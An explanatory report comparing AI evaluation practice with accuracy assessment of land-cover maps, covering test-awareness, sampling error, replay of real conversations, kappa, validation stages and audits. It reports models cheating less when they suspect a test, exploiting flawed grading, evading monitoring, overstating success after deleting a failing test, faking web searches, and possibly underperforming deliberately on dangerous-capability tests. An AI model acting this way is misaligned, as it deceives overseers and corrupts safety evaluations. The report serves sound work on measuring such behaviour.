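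In a simpler experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers a single task, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line. On a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaws. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, although it cheats far less on tasks designed to catch cheating.

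Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite effect at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for.

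Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" comes close to stating the purpose.

The comparison with real use is also imperfect because tasks in tests and in real use are never quite the same. Still, given these experiments, evaluators can't safely assume that every test makes a model look better than it is. The size of the effect also differs between models. An evaluator who found that such a warning lowers cheating by 4 points in Fable 5.1, and applied that correction to Fable 5.2, would have missed most of a 27-point difference.

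### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

Random sampling cannot balance out the effect of being part of a test, because every sampled task is part of one and no other task is. As with a faulty answer key, a larger sample reduces only the random error.

Let T be the rate at which a model misbehaves in tests and U the rate in real use. If an evaluator draws n test tasks at random, the average squared error of the result as an estimate of U is the squared bias plus the variance:

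(T − U)² + T(1 − T)/n

Suppose a model misbehaves in 7% of tests and 10% of real uses. The table shows a typical result for three sample sizes.

| Test tasks | 95% interval | Typical error as an estimate of real use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5.4% to 8.6% | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 6.5% to 7.5% | 3.0 points |

The interval from 100 tasks contains the true 10% only because it is wide. With 10,000 tasks, the interval would be narrow and would exclude the true value. The evaluator could detect the remaining 3 points only by comparing the test results with real use.

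### Removing the clues

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests that developers filter details of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants experiments before anyone formally recommends it.

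Filtering might stop a model from identifying a particular benchmark or inferring how its graders work. It would probably be less effective against the format clues that made OpenAI's private tests recognizable, because a model can recognize an exam-like question without having been trained on text about the test.

### Sampling real use

The most direct solution is to sample transcripts of real use, with the weighting described earlier for rare failures.

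*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for the research group Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. One agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, though it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. If the sessions were a simple random sample, each rate would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may not hold for coding agents in general.

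Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that AI companies usually cannot share their users' conversations for privacy reasons. The best evidence about a model is therefore often available only to the company that made it.

Real use also provides evidence only after people have been exposed to the model. Companies can limit the exposure by starting with their own staff. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks, paused the internal use after incidents, and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in later real use, which is some evidence that tests based on real failures measure the right thing.

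### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to get the benefits of real traffic before release. They call their method deployment simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies and use the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast.
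5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. As the earlier table shows, the detector classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

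The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised them after the release but before looking at the results. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it was closer for 8. Replay is therefore most useful when rates have changed substantially, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

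The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real software, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

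A weakness of replay is that users would have reacted differently to the new model's answers. Williams and colleagues limit this problem by generating only one new reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they used may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. An AI judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

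The sampling frame also has gaps. The main study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A forecast from the remaining conversations may be wrong for the excluded users and conversations. New abilities can also attract uses that don't appear in any earlier conversation.

### A public substitute for private logs

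Outside evaluators can replay WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of them and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private traffic. For three recent models, the WildChat rates were on average within a factor of about three of the private rates. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

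This is good enough to show which failures are common and which are rare, even though the conversations are years old. It works much less well for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. A newer public collection that includes long tasks and tool use would help, but people may be less willing to share conversations that contain their files and work.

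### Harms that cannot wait for a sample

Replay can miss a rare disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this with weights, as map makers do for rare classes. Heavier sampling would not help with dangers that arise only from new uses.

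Some questions also need an answer before anyone outside the company uses the model. Before releasing Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic had to decide which biological safeguards the model needed. Few ordinary conversations involve attempts to build weapons, so replaying them would reveal little about what the model can do for a determined attacker. For these dangers, evaluators still depend on purpose-built tests, which models can usually recognise. A model that recognised such a test might deliberately underperform, and its low score would then be falsely reassuring.

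## What has made evaluators follow good statistical practice?

Map makers have been slow to follow their own field's advice. *Trends in Remote Sensing Accuracy Assessment Approaches in the Context of Natural Resources* (Morales-Barquero et al., 2019) reviewed 282 mapping papers published from 1998 to 2017. Only 56% gave an error matrix, 54% used a probability sample, and 14% reported overall accuracy with a confidence interval.

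The review ends three years after the 2014 guidelines, so it offers little evidence about their effect. But random sampling and confidence intervals were textbook statistics long before 1998. The reviewed papers also appeared in remote sensing journals, whose reviewers and editors evidently did not require either.

Interest in accuracy grew faster than good practice did. Stehman and Foody searched the journal *Remote Sensing of Environment* for articles on land cover. About 40% of those published from 1994 to 2008 also mentioned accuracy, rising to about 50% in the following decade, but an article can easily mention accuracy without measuring it well.

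### The long life of kappa

Morales-Barquero and colleagues also found that 50.4% of the papers from 2012 on reported the kappa coefficient, a statistic that the field's own guidelines had already advised against. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Map makers applied it to the agreement between a map and its reference labels:

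kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The map of cleared forest near the start of this report agrees with the reference labels at 90% of pixels. The map marks 26% of pixels as cleared, and the reference labels mark 20%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "cleared" at 5.2% of pixels (0.26 × 0.20) and both would be "not cleared" at 59.2% (0.74 × 0.80). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 64.4%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.72.

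Kappa is appealing because it reveals when a map is worthless. A map that labels every pixel "not cleared" is 80% accurate here, but its kappa is zero. Its producer's accuracy for the cleared class is also zero, which reveals the problem just as well and is easier to interpret.

Pontius and Millones made the best-known case against kappa in *Death to Kappa* (2011). They argued that comparing a map with random labelling is rarely useful, since nobody would use a random map, and proposed dividing the map's errors into two parts. Quantity disagreement is the error from marking too much or too little of a class, here 6 points (26% minus 20%). Allocation disagreement is the remaining 4 points, which come from marking the right amount of clearing in the wrong places. Map makers can act on these numbers, for example by making the algorithm stricter to reduce quantity disagreement.

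Stehman and Foody add that kappa corrects for chance when no correction is needed, because a correctly labeled pixel is correct however the algorithm arrived at the label. They also say that kappa estimates chance agreement wrongly. Someone guessing between two labels with equal probability would be right half the time, but kappa's figure of 64.4% assumes a guesser who already knows roughly how common clearing is.

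Kappa also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. In 1,000 pixels, this map correctly labels 180 as cleared, misses 20 cleared pixels and wrongly labels 80 as cleared. A map of another forest with 180 correct, 80 missed and 20 wrongly labeled as cleared would have the same kappa, 0.72. AI researchers often use kappa to compare a model judge with human graders. The judge in the earlier worked example has a kappa of 0.69, which doesn't reveal that its pass rate is 7 percentage points too high. Kappa is easier to defend for its original purpose, comparing two people when neither is the standard for the other.

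Stehman and Foody trace the use of kappa in mapping to the early 1980s, when researchers borrowed methods for analysing tables of counts. Habit probably kept it in use. Software calculates it automatically, and authors want numbers they can compare with earlier papers. A 1979 proposal to check at least 50 pixels per class has lasted similarly. Simple conventions, sound or not, seem to spread more easily than principles.

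### What pushed map makers to improve

CEOS gives map makers a scale of four validation stages to aim for, as Tyukavina and colleagues explain:

- **Stage 1:** The sample can be small and need not be random or cover the whole period mapped.
- **Stage 2:** The map needs a probability sample of more than 30 places and a peer-reviewed publication, although the methods may have flaws or gaps.
- **Stage 3:** The assessment follows good practice throughout and gives standard errors for overall accuracy and for each class.
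- **Stage 4:** The map makers also repeat the assessment whenever they update the map or extend it to new years.

A new map can go straight to stage 3, as the protocol recommends. CEOS also keeps a public list of maps that have reached at least stage 2. Volunteer experts review new maps for the list and can leave one out if its sampling was flawed or its methods were poorly described.

Some customers have set requirements too. The Global Climate Observing System, which specifies the data climate scientists need, requires an independent accuracy assessment for any land cover product it accepts. Payments for reducing deforestation also gave countries a reason to care about margins of error.

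Good validation needs money set aside early. The first CEOS protocol, in 2006, suggested spending at least a third of a project's cost and effort on validation, and the current one recommends at least 30% of the budget. It also recommends keeping this money separate from the budget for training data and planning the validation before mapping starts. Even so, a lack of dedicated funding is one of the main reasons few maps reach stage 4.

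No study has measured how much each of these pressures helped. Journal review alone was not enough, since many published papers lacked a probability sample. This makes it a weakness of the CEOS scale that it counts peer review as independent verification from stage 2 upward.

Practice remains uneven among the 12 recent global land cover maps in the protocol's table. The table lists all 12 at stage 2 or higher, but seven have no published reference data, including the only two that have fully reached stage 4. One map is listed at stage 3, but its makers compiled existing datasets instead of drawing a probability sample, so by the protocol's definition it should be at stage 1.

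Many other global maps have had no rigorous assessment at all. Tyukavina and colleagues worry that AI will make this worse, because maps are becoming much quicker to produce but not to check. Some makers may then promote their maps for their appearance or frequent updates.

### Standards for AI evaluation

AI evaluators have more guidance than they did two years ago, but much of it is provisional and voluntary. NIST released its draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have issued a final version, as a guide published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to the draft. In August, NIST sought comments on a separate draft on designing custom evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

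Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that the first draft should treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough. In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. The guide does not cover how to interpret results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more specific standard for chemical and biological risks. It is a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models. Under it, companies should report the number of test questions, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether they wrote this down in advance. The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could score well with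 a poor test if it described the test clearly.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act places legal duties on the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its code of practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The safety chapter applies only to a small number of providers, which the chairs who led the drafting took to be about 5 to 15. Companies that follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to:

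- run evaluations that are valid and that others could reproduce
- elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale, including all relevant evaluation results and how they were obtained
- attach at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

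Random selection stops a company from showing only its most flattering transcripts. But five examples are too few to show how common a problem is. If a fault affected 45% of the transcripts, a random sample of five would still miss it about one time in twenty. The AI Office can ask for more, and would usually need to for the check to be useful.

### What developers report in practice

The best evidence on company reports covers three published just before STREAM existed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they let the companies respond before settling the ratings.

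Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but each generally met far fewer for any single test. The Opus 4 report met at most 11, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 that applied. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No report included an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or specified a result that would have disproved its conclusions.

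All three companies used versions of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. The companies could therefore improve their reporting a good deal by copying one another.

The o3 report shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier format may have been unable to show the difference.

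These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they provide little evidence about less open companies. Finding out whether STREAM has changed anything would require repeating the study on newer reports.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 publicly reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to generate the answers. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

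For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences probably come from legitimate choices of setup, but nobody can tell which without the missing details. Some details that the database counts as missing may also have been reported in places its automated collection did not reach.

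Statistical tests are rare in benchmark research too. Bean and colleagues found them in 16.0% of the papers they reviewed, close to the 14% of mapping papers that reported a confidence interval for overall accuracy. The two figures measure different things, but availability alone did not make basic statistics common in either field.

Public evidence on compliance with the European code is scarce. Companies may send their reports to the AI Office through a secure channel, so outsiders cannot easily check them. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that leading companies' safety frameworks had become more complete as legal deadlines approached. This suggests regulation had some effect. But some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

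Reuel and colleagues think that forms and checklists have failed to spread partly because they create extra work. Their system fills in most of a record from existing sources. If they are right, evaluation software that calculates clustered standard errors by default may do more good than another guideline. Kappa probably spread through mapping largely because software calculated it by default, so the choice of default matters.

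### What each CEOS stage would require of an AI evaluation

The CEOS scale could be adapted to AI. The table is a proposal by analogy, not a published standard.

| Stage | What an AI evaluation would need |
|---|---|
| 1 | A described set of tasks, chosen in any way, with a score |
| 2 | A random sample from a declared pool of tasks or from real use, with methods that outside experts have reviewed |
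| 3 | Also a checked answer key and grader, standard errors that allow for clustering, separate results for important groups, and full details of the setup |
| 4 | A new assessment whenever the model, its tools or its main uses change |

Most public benchmarks would be at stage 1, including some very good ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* would be there because it includes only questions that leading models had failed. As with maps, the stage would describe the quality of the evaluation, not of the model, so a dangerous model could have a stage 3 evaluation.

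Stage 4 would be harder for AI developers than for map makers, because developers may change a model every few weeks, while map makers often update a map once a year. The European Commission lets companies skip some work, including external evaluation, if a new model is similar to an older one already found safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error".

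A small test cannot show this. If two models each score 80% on separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 11 percentage points. A company relying on this exemption therefore needs a large test in which both models answer the same questions.

### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

Map accuracy guidelines recommend publishing the reference data and label for every sampled place so that anyone can look for mistakes. If privacy rules forbid giving a field plot's exact location, Tyukavina and colleagues want the data shared without it.

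Publishing an AI test, however, can spoil it for the next model, so the International Network's guide suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Evaluators can publish ordinary questions once they have retired them, but questions containing information that could help someone build a weapon may have to stay private for good.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Outside reviewers could find the doubtful answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because they could read it. A private test with as many faults might go uncorrected for years.

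One compromise is to publish an example question, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary. Reed and colleagues recommend this because it shows readers what kind of knowledge a test measures. Anthropic's report, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not make clear whether they required simple recall or complex planning. But an example chosen by the company may not be typical, and one question reveals almost nothing about the error rate in the answer key.

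Evaluators could also publish the score for each question, identifying the question only by an anonymous number and a code for its group, much like sharing map data without locations. Outsiders could then recalculate the standard error, allow for clustering and compare two models question by question, but they could not check the answers. If developers can submit models repeatedly, the evaluator should release these scores only after retiring the questions, because detailed feedback would make it easier to tune a model to the test.

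### Auditors with sealed access

Companies can still show an independent auditor anything that must stay private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give sensitive details to a third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include the third party's statement in the public report.

A useful audit would test the answer key and the grading, as well as confirm that the documents exist. The auditor could have experts answer a random sample of questions without seeing the key, regrade a random sample of the model's answers, and publish the error rates but not the questions. If the experts found no errors in the key for 300 randomly chosen questions, then by the rule of three the key's error rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the experts catch every mistake.

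The weak point of an audit is the auditor's independence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers judged that companies' external evaluators were not truly independent and that companies had not adequately checked whether test results held outside the test. A company that chooses and pays its auditor, and decides what the auditor may see, has considerable influence over the result.

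The European Commission's code addresses part of this problem. It calls for outside evaluators in most cases, with enough time and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within confidentiality rules. But companies still appoint the evaluators, and can go without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

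Auditors would be more independent if a public body chose them and paid them from a common fee. NIST already runs sealed tests itself, though participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. But a government tester may lack experts in a narrow field or come under political pressure.

Sealed audits are the best available compromise for hazardous tests, where the alternative is usually to take the company's word. They are a poor substitute for openness in ordinary benchmarks, because one auditor can miss an error that thousands of readers would have found. Evaluators should still publish ordinary benchmark questions and answers after retiring them.
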